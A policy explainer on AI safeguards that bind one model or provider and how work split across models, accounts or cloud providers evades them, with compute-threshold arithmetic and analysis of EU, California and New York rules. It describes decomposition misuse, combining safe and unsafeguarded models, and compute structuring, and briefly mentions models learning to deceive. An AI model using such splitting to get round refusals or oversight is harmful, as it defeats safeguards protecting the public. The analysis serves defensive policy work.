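# AI safeguards that bind one model or provider, and how work split across several gets around them

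## What single-unit safeguards are and how work is split around them

AI safeguards are the rules, tests and technical measures that governments and companies use to try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some are laws for the developers of the largest models, and others are software that stops a chatbot from answering dangerous questions. Most are single-unit safeguards, which apply to one thing at a time. For example, a regulator examines one model, or a company examines one customer's account, and acts if that model or account goes over a limit. An aggregate control applies to a total instead, such as everything one person does across several accounts, or all the computing that one buyer rents from several companies.

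The difference matters because people can split their work or substitute another provider. Splitting means dividing work so that each part stays below a threshold or looks harmless alone. Substitution means taking a request or training job to another provider after the first refuses it or comes under regulation.

### Training runs, models, clusters, accounts and companies

In a training run, a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The best-known rule for training runs is in the European Union's AI Act. It sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, counting all runs on that model together. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate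 the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). The Act already applies in part and, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, will take full effect in 2028.

Other safeguards apply to the finished model, regardless of what it took to build. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate a model before its release and restrict access to it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million.

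A computing cluster is a group of chips that fast connections join into one large machine. The current example of a safeguard on single clusters is still a proposal, under which owners would have to register clusters above a certain size. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines how much training a developer could do on clusters too small for any of the proposed registers.

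Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already routinely control access by account. They can suspend a customer or limit how many chips the customer gets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of enforcement tools, rates this as feasible now, unlike most controls that engineers would have to build into the chips.

Some safeguards apply to a whole company. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the AI Act, must decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles to fill: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These roles cover all of the company's models, but nobody in them is responsible for what a customer does with a competitor's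 model.

### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed would correspond to FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Writers differ on which operations to include in the total. The article counts only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad body of data, while the EU counts more than that.

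Regulators like training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. More compute also tends to go with more capable models, though the link is loose. The article recommends treating a compute threshold as a first filter that leads to closer scrutiny.

For a language model, two numbers are enough for a good estimate: the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens in the training data (D). A token is a word or a piece of one. Erben and colleagues derive the formula as follows. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations. This is the forward pass. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so that the next prediction is better, costs about twice as much, or four operations per parameter. That makes six operations for every parameter and every token:

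training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63% of the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the presumption does not apply. With the same number of parameters, the developer could train on about 24 trillion tokens before crossing it.

The formula leaves out some operations, chiefly those that grow with the length of the texts in the training data. The error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. An error that size would not put the 70-billion-parameter model above the threshold. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N should include only the active ones.

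A second method calculates training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission (2025) accepts both methods in its guidelines for developers. In one of its examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours to train. At a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% use, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The hardware method is more practical for oversight because a cloud company knows how many chip-hours it has sold but usually doesn't know what its customer's model looks like.

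Suppose a company trains two separate 70-billion-parameter models. Training them takes 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is more than the EU's threshold, but neither model crosses it alone. Erben and colleagues think it is right to count the models separately, even when software sends each question to whichever model is better at it, because such a combination typically can't do anything that its members couldn't already do. If that is wrong, a limit on each model is a poor guide to what several models can do together.

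### Usage policies, refusal training and misuse filters

Once a model is on the market, the company that runs it relies on its own safeguards. These differ in the information they work on, though people often call them all "guardrails".

A usage policy sets out in writing what customers may not do with the service. It can forbid a purpose, such as fraud, wherever the customer carries it out. But the company learns of that purpose only from what the customer types, its own records or an outside complaint. It usually punishes violations by closing the account, often after the harm has occurred.

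In refusal training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters until it declines certain requests, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding the ones they prefer. The model can judge a request only from the current conversation and any notes from earlier chats that the product supplies. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept that this training makes models less likely to comply with openly harmful requests, but call it incomplete because the harmful purpose may not appear in any single request.

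A misuse filter is software, separate from the model, that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags those it classifies as dangerous. The company can update it without retraining the model. The simplest filters judge each message alone. A filter can also judge a request together with earlier ones, which is called stateful monitoring.

A customer might ask a model for a polite letter reminding a client about an unpaid invoice. This is ordinary office work if the invoice is real, but if the customer has invented it, the letter is part of a fraud and the usage policy forbids it. The text is the same in both cases, so neither the model nor a filter that reads only this message can tell them apart. Fifty such letters in an afternoon, all to different firms, would be a better clue to fraud, but only for someone who can see all fifty. The company could refuse to write any invoice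 reminders, but this would cause many false blocks, meaning refusals of legitimate users' requests.

These safeguards also depend on who runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's oversight, filter or account records. The refusal training is built into the parameters, but whoever downloads them can undo it with further training.

### Three ways around a safeguard

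The first method is to split a training job. Splitting or disguising computing jobs to stay below a compute threshold is called compute structuring. Egan and Heim (2023) warned in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that developers might break a large project into smaller ones, each too small for a cloud company to have to report. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe a version in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* in which the parts run at the same time with different cloud companies.

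Compute structuring differs from distributed training in its aim, which is to avoid detection under a rule. Distributed training means training one model on hardware in several places joined by ordinary networks, and companies have lawful reasons to do it. Kryś and colleagues point to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, which their developers trained across more than one data centre, and they expect the practice to spread because a single site often can't get enough electricity. Splitting a job changes what each cloud company can notice, but it doesn't change the developer's obligations under the AI Act, which counts all of a model's training wherever it took place.

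Decomposition misuse means getting harmful help by asking for parts that each look harmless and combining the answers. It does not involve training. Liao and colleagues give the innocent example of someone building a robot who asks about battery chemistry in one chat, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third. The questions share hardly any words, and none mentions a robot. The person combines the answers into one project outside the model, where the company can't see it. A misuser would do the same with a project the company forbids.

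Substitution doesn't require splitting the work. A user whose request one chatbot refuses can put the same request, word for word, to a chatbot with looser rules or to an open-weight model at home. Developers can use substitution too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* names this as the main weakness of account suspension, since a customer can move to a cloud company in a country with lighter regulation, and a firm with its own chips doesn't need a cloud company.

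One way to distinguish splitting from substitution is to ask whether a perfect memory would help the first company. It would help a great deal if a person asks all the robot questions there, provided the company also has linkage, the ability to tell that separate accounts or requests belong to the same person or group. It would not help against substitution, because the company has already recognised and refused the request, and the rest happens elsewhere. A person can also combine the two by putting each part of a task to a different company, so no single company has the whole set of questions to remember.

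How much this matters depends on misuse uplift, which here means how much more often a misuser succeeds with a strong safeguarded model than with a weak unsafeguarded one alone. If the weak model would have done the job anyway, the parts obtained from the strong one add little.

### Why a limit on each part does not limit the sum

Both kinds of splitting exploit the same gap. If a rule limits each part to some amount T, a person with n parts can reach n × T without breaking it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats an example from the research organisation RAND. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which could on paper be split into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. A cloud company that had to report only jobs larger than 10^22 FLOP would report none of them. This arithmetic doesn't establish that anyone could turn 58 small jobs into one good model at an affordable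 price.

The limit holds for the total only if someone adds up the parts. Computing jobs are easy to add up once the figures are in one place, because they are all measured in FLOP. Requests to a chatbot are harder because they have no common unit. Someone checking questions about a battery, a motor and a sensor must work out that they serve one purpose.

The word "structuring" comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers make several deposits just under that amount. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office, gives the example of $9,900 deposits on different days. The bank does not have to add these together for its report, but a customer who makes them to avoid the report is still structuring, which US law forbids. Egan and Heim borrowed both the term and part of the remedy. They proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks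 for cloud companies, which would require providers to verify who their customers are.

Banks have also found that deposits which could be parts of one larger sum often aren't. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from the US bank regulators' joint council, tells examiners not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on a Monday and again on the Wednesday. The bank should look at the account's history first. A chatbot company that receives three questions, about batteries, motors and sensors, has a similar problem, but it may not know whether they came from one customer or three.

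## Four views on what safeguards should bind

Researchers and policy writers disagree about what to do when people can split work into parts that no safeguard catches. Some would keep safeguards that bind a single model or provider and repair their weak points. A second group would test models together, and a third would control totals at the places where someone can add up the parts. A fourth would put less effort into models and more into protecting attackers' targets, such as email accounts and computer networks.

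### Keep compute thresholds as a first filter

A regulator can't examine every new model closely, so it needs an easy way to choose which ones to examine. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that training compute is the best measure available for this. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting text, models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Each of these relationships is loose, and they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They accept this because compute is easy to calculate and the figure is available before training starts.

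A threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $7 million, and ten times as much for 10^26 FLOP, not counting staff or earlier experiments. In July 2024 they knew of only a handful of models above 10^25. But the computing a dollar buys was doubling about every 2.1 years, and at that rate the $7 million run would cost about $3.5 million by mid-2026. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more developers, so its defenders want regulators to be able to move it.

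Tests should then decide which precautions the developer of a model above the threshold must take. The EU's AI Act roughly follows this plan. A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. Other EU laws use similar filters. For example, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties, even though reaching that number doesn't change the platform itself.

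*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives several reasons to keep the filter rather than test every model for dangerous capabilities. Thorough tests are expensive, and a developer can run them only after paying for the training. Testers have no common standard, so two of them can reach different results on the same model. It is much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability than to show that it has one. A developer who knows which test decides the matter could also train the model to do badly on it.

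Heim and Koessler also think that compute thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. On this argument, a company that trains ten small models instead of one large one has ten weak models, which the regulator can safely ignore. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that the rules have gaps and recommends changes to close them.

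All this depends on training compute remaining a good guide to what a model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that the measure suited regulators because they could see which companies were buying large amounts of computing and roughly predict what the next model could do. Caputo already saw signs that this was ending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024 that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, partly because it did more computing while answering each question. It would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask why hundreds of small models working together should be less dangerous than one large model. If they aren't,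 the ten small models in the example above may need a regulator's attention.

### Test models in combination

Most safety tests judge a model on its own. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, argue that this is inadequate. Their argument has three premises:

1. People can divide many harmful tasks into smaller ones.
2. Some of the parts are hard but look harmless, while others are openly harmful but easy.
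3. A strong model with good safeguards will do the hard parts, and a weak model without safeguards will do the harmful ones.

A person with access to both models may therefore complete a task that the strong model would refuse and the weak model couldn't manage. The strong model never produces anything harmful. A developer who tests only the strong model will see it refuse the whole task and may conclude that it is safe to release.

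Cheating on homework can work the same way. Suppose a developer trains a strong model to refuse to write school essays. A pupil asks it to explain the causes of the First World War and point out the best evidence for each, as a good tutor would. The pupil then gives the answer to a weak model that will write essays for anyone. The resulting essay is better than the weak model would have produced alone, even though the strong model never broke its rule.

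The argument for counting each model's training compute separately was that a combination typically can't do anything its members couldn't do. That argument and the one from Jones and colleagues can both be right. The strong model in the example can write the essay but refuses to, and the weak model helps the pupil get around the refusal. A regulator who wants to know what models can do may learn enough by testing them one at a time, provided the tests cover abilities that the models refuse to use, but a developer who relies on refusals to prevent misuse will not learn enough that way.

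Testing for this kind of misuse requires a different definition of failure. An ordinary test checks whether the model produced forbidden text. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much the model's answers help someone work out something they shouldn't know. They start with a question that has one correct answer. Let p be the probability that the person asking gives to the correct answer before using the model, and q the probability afterwards. In their experiments the "person" is a weaker AI model, whose probabilities the researchers can read directly. The score is:

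leaked information = q × log(q / p)

The logarithm measures how much the probability grew, and multiplying by q, the final probability, gives more weight to cases where the person ends up fairly sure of the right answer. With natural logarithms, a conversation that takes someone from 10% to 90% scores 0.9 × log(9), or about 1.98. A conversation that takes someone from 0.1% to 0.9% also makes them nine times more confident, but it scores only about 0.02 because they still have almost no idea of the answer. An ordinary test would pass both conversations if no single answer contained anything forbidden.

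Glukhov and colleagues also show mathematically that a provider can't limit this leakage without making the model less useful to honest users, because both groups want much of the same information. So even if a test correctly finds that a strong model helps misusers, the developer might have no good remedy. For example, refusing to explain the causes of the First World War would stop some cheating, but it would also block a very large number of legitimate requests.

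Twenty models make 190 pairs to test, and a developer can't test a new model with the ones that competitors will release next year. It would be more practical to test each new strong model with one or two of the best models that have no working safeguards, and to repeat the tests as those models improve.

### Control totals where someone can add up the parts

In training, a few companies handle many of the parts. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that developers train the most advanced models in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and that many rent these centres because they are so expensive to build. The cloud company knows how many chip-hours it has sold and can probably tell from technical data whether a customer is training a model or running one. Governments often know these things only from what the developer tells them.

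Heim and colleagues conclude that cloud companies should keep records of their largest customers' use, check what those customers tell regulators, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. Airlines and banks already have similar legal duties. Airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board, and banks must keep records that help the authorities find laundered money.

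This works only if someone collects the records from every cloud company a developer uses. Even then, a cloud company can't currently tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues say the scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it, because otherwise developers could move their work to countries with weaker oversight. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is more pessimistic. He thinks governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders, but that the difficulty of verification makes controls on the most advanced AI development unlike any earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

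In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball (2024) objected that if customer checks start at a set amount of computing, evaders know exactly how small to make each part of their work. He wasn't sure developers would be able to split a large training run between different companies' data centres, but he expected the methods to improve because nearly everyone in AI research would benefit from them.

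A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed avoiding this problem by applying the law to any developer that spends more than a set amount on advanced AI in a year, for example $1 billion. If a company spends $200 million on each of six training runs in a year, its total is $1.2 billion and the law applies, regardless of where the runs took place or how small each one was.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have other reasons for regulating companies. Some dangers come from a developer's conduct, such as careless handling of a secret training method or poor checks on employees, and have little to do with any one model. Others come from combining two models in the same company. One might be able to carry out long projects on its own but lack dangerous knowledge of biology, which a weaker model has. Jones and colleagues worry about the same situation, except that here one organisation holds both models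 and can be made responsible for them together.

A company could try to stay under the spending limit by dividing its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, where they can treat companies under common control as one. They add that so few firms work on the most advanced models that any attempt would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models from developers that spend far below the limit.

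Controls on cloud customers and company spending also miss a good deal of misuse, because someone can ask two chatbots harmless-looking questions without buying much computing power or having a research budget.

### Defend the targets

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, doubt that improving models can solve this problem. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The message may be an ordinary email about a project deadline. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model writing the email is never given.

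The reminder about an invented invoice and much other misuse pose the same difficulty. Better training doesn't help, because the misuser chooses which facts to reveal to the model, and good judgement can't supply the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit where attackers use the model's output. Against phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which companies have been improving for decades.

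A defence of this kind works the same way however the attacker got the email. Splitting the job between three chatbots doesn't get the email past the scanner, nor does switching to a model with no safeguards. This is the main appeal of defending targets for anyone who thinks splitting and substitution are easy.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a more recent and broader version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, of which work on the models themselves is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, the most neglected kind and say it must become central. They also argue that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it, an idea Narayanan and Kapoor developed in *AI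 as Normal Technology* (2025). If so, defenders should have some time to prepare. But a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a year to replace its software, so slow adaptation could also favour the attacker.

Work on biological threats suggests what such a mix of defences could contain. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers safeguards on general AI models, screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, disease monitoring, methods for tracing an attack to its source, and stronger supply chains. A laboratory can screen an order for synthetic DNA without knowing how many chatbots the customer consulted.

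Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defending targets is a heavy burden and that it falls mostly on people who didn't build the models. Now that anyone can generate a realistic video, for example, everybody has to be more careful about believing what they see. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden but say the law has no way to make them. Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI policy, has argued on his blog *Jural Networks* that giving everyone a technology that favours defenders can still increase risk. This could happen, for instance, if defenders are slow to use it or if some targets have nobody to defend them.

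### Whether safety is a property of a model

O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He agreed with many of their points but objected to the sweeping claim in their title. He wrote that some safety measures make sense in the model, and others in the product around it or the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes judgement in each case.

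The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also name exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should always refuse to make because they are harmful however they are used. O'Keefe does not claim that a safe model is enough.

When a model lacks the context to tell good requests from bad ones, the choice to refuse them all depends on how much honest users would lose. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay first listed sexual images of people who hadn't consented as another exception. A reader pointed out that these images are a perfect example of missing context, because the model has no information about who has consented. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this in a correction, but added that many developers reasonably refuse to generate any nudity, because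 honest users lose little by it. Refusing to write any emails would be absurd, even though the model lacks context there too, because honest users would lose far more.

"Safety is not a model property" can mean that nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it, which is largely right about misuse. It can also mean that changing the model does little good, but that doesn't follow from the first reading. Road safety depends on drivers and the weather as well as cars, and better brakes still prevent crashes.

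Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that safety is usually a property of a model, but they differ in wanting to regulate the companies that build and run AI systems, partly because some risks arise before anyone outside the company uses the model. For instance, a model might learn during training to deceive people, which its users would be unlikely to notice and an email scanner would not prevent.

### Which views fit together

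These views are largely compatible. Heim co-wrote both the case for compute thresholds and the case for record-keeping by cloud companies, and the two proposals support each other. The threshold identifies which training runs matter, and the cloud company's records help a regulator check that developers have reported them. A regulator could then use compute to pick out the models that need testing and require developers to test them both alone and in combination with weaker models.

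Thresholds can also be combined with company-wide rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as a possible intermediate step, a law that would apply to all of a developer's risky activities once it had trained a single model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They also say massive spending on resilience would be justified if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They think a company can judge an account from hundreds of past requests much more reliably than a model can judge a single request as it arrives.

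These views conflict mostly over what safeguards should rely on. Heim and Koessler would use a measurement of the model to decide when the law applies, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this measurement will get worse. Supporters of controls on computing hope to know who is building the most capable models and to stop those who break the rules, whereas Kapoor and colleagues plan for a world in which almost anyone can get capable models. In a 2024 essay, Ball went further, warning that governments that try too hard to control AI could drive its development out of sight.

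A person can also hold different views about training and about chatbots. Computing jobs are much easier to add up than requests, so someone who favours strict totals for computing could reasonably prefer email scanners to a shared record of everyone's conversations.

### The facts that divide them

Much of the disagreement depends on four factual questions. One is how difficult or expensive it is to split the work. If training a model in small pieces costs several times as much, or produces a much worse model, then a threshold on each piece will stop most evaders without any further control. If splitting is easy and cheap, the threshold mainly burdens honest developers. Splitting chatbot requests takes skill and time, because the user has to divide the task sensibly and put the answers back together.

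People also disagree about how much a misuser gains. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to compare each new model with what people can already do using existing models and other tools. If a strong model's harmless answers add little to that, developers don't have much reason to test combinations of models or link users' accounts. But if those answers turn a hopeless attempt into a likely success, the model's refusals are weak evidence that it is safe to release.

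The ability to detect splitting matters most to people who want to control totals. A cloud company that can't tell a piece of a large training run from an ordinary job has nothing useful to add up, and neither does a chatbot company that can't tell a misuser's questions from a student's. The worse detection turns out to be, the stronger the case for defending targets, since an email scanner can work without information about how an email was produced.

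The last question is how burdensome it would be to add up each customer's use across providers. For computing, the burden may be modest, because the bills already exist and only a few very large customers would come under scrutiny. For chatbots, competing companies could end up sharing information about millions of people's conversations and refusing some honest users because of what they asked another company's chatbot.

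## How laws count training compute, and what the count leaves out

A developer can avoid a legal duty by splitting a training job only if the law doesn't add the pieces together. Four of the best-known rules in the United States and the European Union count compute separately for each model. They differ in which work on the model they include and in how they treat a second company that continues the first one's work.

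| Rule | Threshold | What goes into the count | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Training, without further detail | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | All computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The original training run and later modifications | In force since January 2026 |
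| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### What each rule includes

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and safety tests. It set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order left open whether fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, counted towards the total. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, but the two state laws still use the 10^26 figure.

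The EU's count is much more detailed. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally include all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material made by an AI model), unless that data is public. The count leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and research that only added to the staff's knowledge.

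A developer that merges the parameters of two models must count the compute used to train both. If the company in the earlier example could merge its two 70-billion-parameter models, the count would be 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP and the EU's presumption would apply, although it doesn't apply to either model separately.

A developer also can't restart the count by renaming a fine-tuned version. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that a developer's later work on its own model never creates a new model, even after release. The developer must estimate the total compute before pre-training begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, keep tracking the total for as long as the model exists.

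These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. That enforcement has begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. EU lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act this year, but the National Law Review reports that they did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

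California's SB 53 was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of the largest models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows clause by clause that the amended version uses California's definition of a covered model. New York adds a requirement that the model be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities' academic research.

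Both laws could still change. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains.

### When two firms train one model in California

Suppose firm A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Firm B obtains the parameters, continues training with another 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases the result. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53, but neither firm reached the threshold alone. SB 53 defines the model and the developer separately, so the result counts as a frontier model but neither firm counts as a frontier developer.

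The statute text published by Counsel Stack defines a "frontier model" as a general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers) or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The wording doesn't require one company to have done all the work. Firm A's version, at 8 × 10^25 operations, is below the threshold, but Firm B has changed a preceding model, so its version counts as 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model.

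The duties, however, fall on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to reach the threshold. Firm A has used 8 × 10^25 and firm B 3 × 10^25. On a literal reading, the model is a frontier model, but neither firm is a frontier developer. Nobody would have to publish the report on the model that the law otherwise requires by the day of release, or tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days.

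The literal reading, which counts only the computing firm B itself used, is stronger than the reading its opponents could argue for in court. They could say that firm B "used" firm A's computing by building on it, because the definition of a developer refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. But this stretches the words about what the person has used. The drafters also knew how to add companies together, because they count a developer's revenue jointly with that of companies under common control, and they wrote no such rule for computing.

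The condition about the developer's own use probably also has a sensible purpose. If firm A had used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and a small company had then adapted the model with 10^22, the small company's version would also be a frontier model. Without the condition, the small company would have to submit the same report as firm A. The condition exempts the small company, but also firm B, which did more than a quarter of the work on a model that no other company has to report.

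New York adopted the same definitions, so it has the same problem. Its regulators may find it easier to fix because, as Gluck notes, they can write their own rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

### When a second firm modifies a model in the EU

If a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a later modification adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10% above the EU threshold.

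If the original developer does the extra work, or pays someone to do it, all the training compute counts toward one model. The total is above the threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed it.

If an independent company modifies the model, the Commission first considers whether that company has become the "provider" of the modified model, the party legally responsible for it. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is 3 × 10^24, and the modification used only 2 × 10^24. The company is therefore not a provider, and the original developer is still responsible only for a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Under this test, nobody has to notify the Commission that the modified model is on the market, even though its training used 1.1 ×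 10^25 FLOP in total.

If the second company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed figure instead. For a model that it doesn't class as a systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The modification used 60 times as much, so the company becomes a provider, with at least the ordinary duties to document its changes and respect copyright. A company that knows more about the original model can therefore end up with fewer duties.

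The Commission's draft would have closed the gap by counting the original training and the modification together. If the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the modifier could take on the duties for systemic risk. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop this rule. It argued that modifiers often can't find out how much compute the original training used, because developers have to disclose it only to the authorities. It also warned that a tiny change could push the total over the threshold, which might deter a small company from making a minor safety fix. The final guidelines use only the one-third test to decide which modifiers become providers.

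The industry's warning is persuasive for tiny changes, but the modification in this example used 22% as much compute as the original training. The Commission could have ignored small changes and still added up larger ones. It still has some room to act, because the one-third test is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

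The numbers are also inexact, because the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold before any modification.

Firms A and B from the Californian example would both have duties in the EU. Firm A's model is far above the 10^25 threshold, so it counts as a systemic risk. Firm B used 3 × 10^25, which is more than a third of the training compute of firm A's model (about 2.7 × 10^25), so firm B would become a provider as well. Firm B's model would also count as a systemic risk because firm A's does.

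### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation means training a small model on a large one's outputs. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute, so a law that counts only the compute used to train the small model may not cover that model.

New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing. It also covered any model that a developer distilled from one of these, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the act could have reached distilled models with roughly a fourteenth of the computing that the main threshold required.

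The distillation clause in New York's RAISE Act never took effect. The final version adopted California's definition of a covered model, which has no such clause, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also defines large developers by revenue instead of computing. In both states, a distilled model now needs 10^26 operations of its own to be covered.

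Under EU rules, a developer that distills a model from a larger "parent" model doesn't have to count the compute used to train the parent. But if the parent's outputs aren't public, the developer must count the compute used to generate them, including any it discarded.

Suppose a parent with 400 billion parameters writes 2 trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Writing text requires only the forward pass, so the factor in the formula is 2 instead of 6:

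writing the text: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

training the small model: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is about 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU's threshold, and generating the text accounts for more than 80% of it. If the parent model generates ten times as much text and the developer keeps only the best tenth, the small model trains on the same amount of text as before, but the count rises to about 1.6 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

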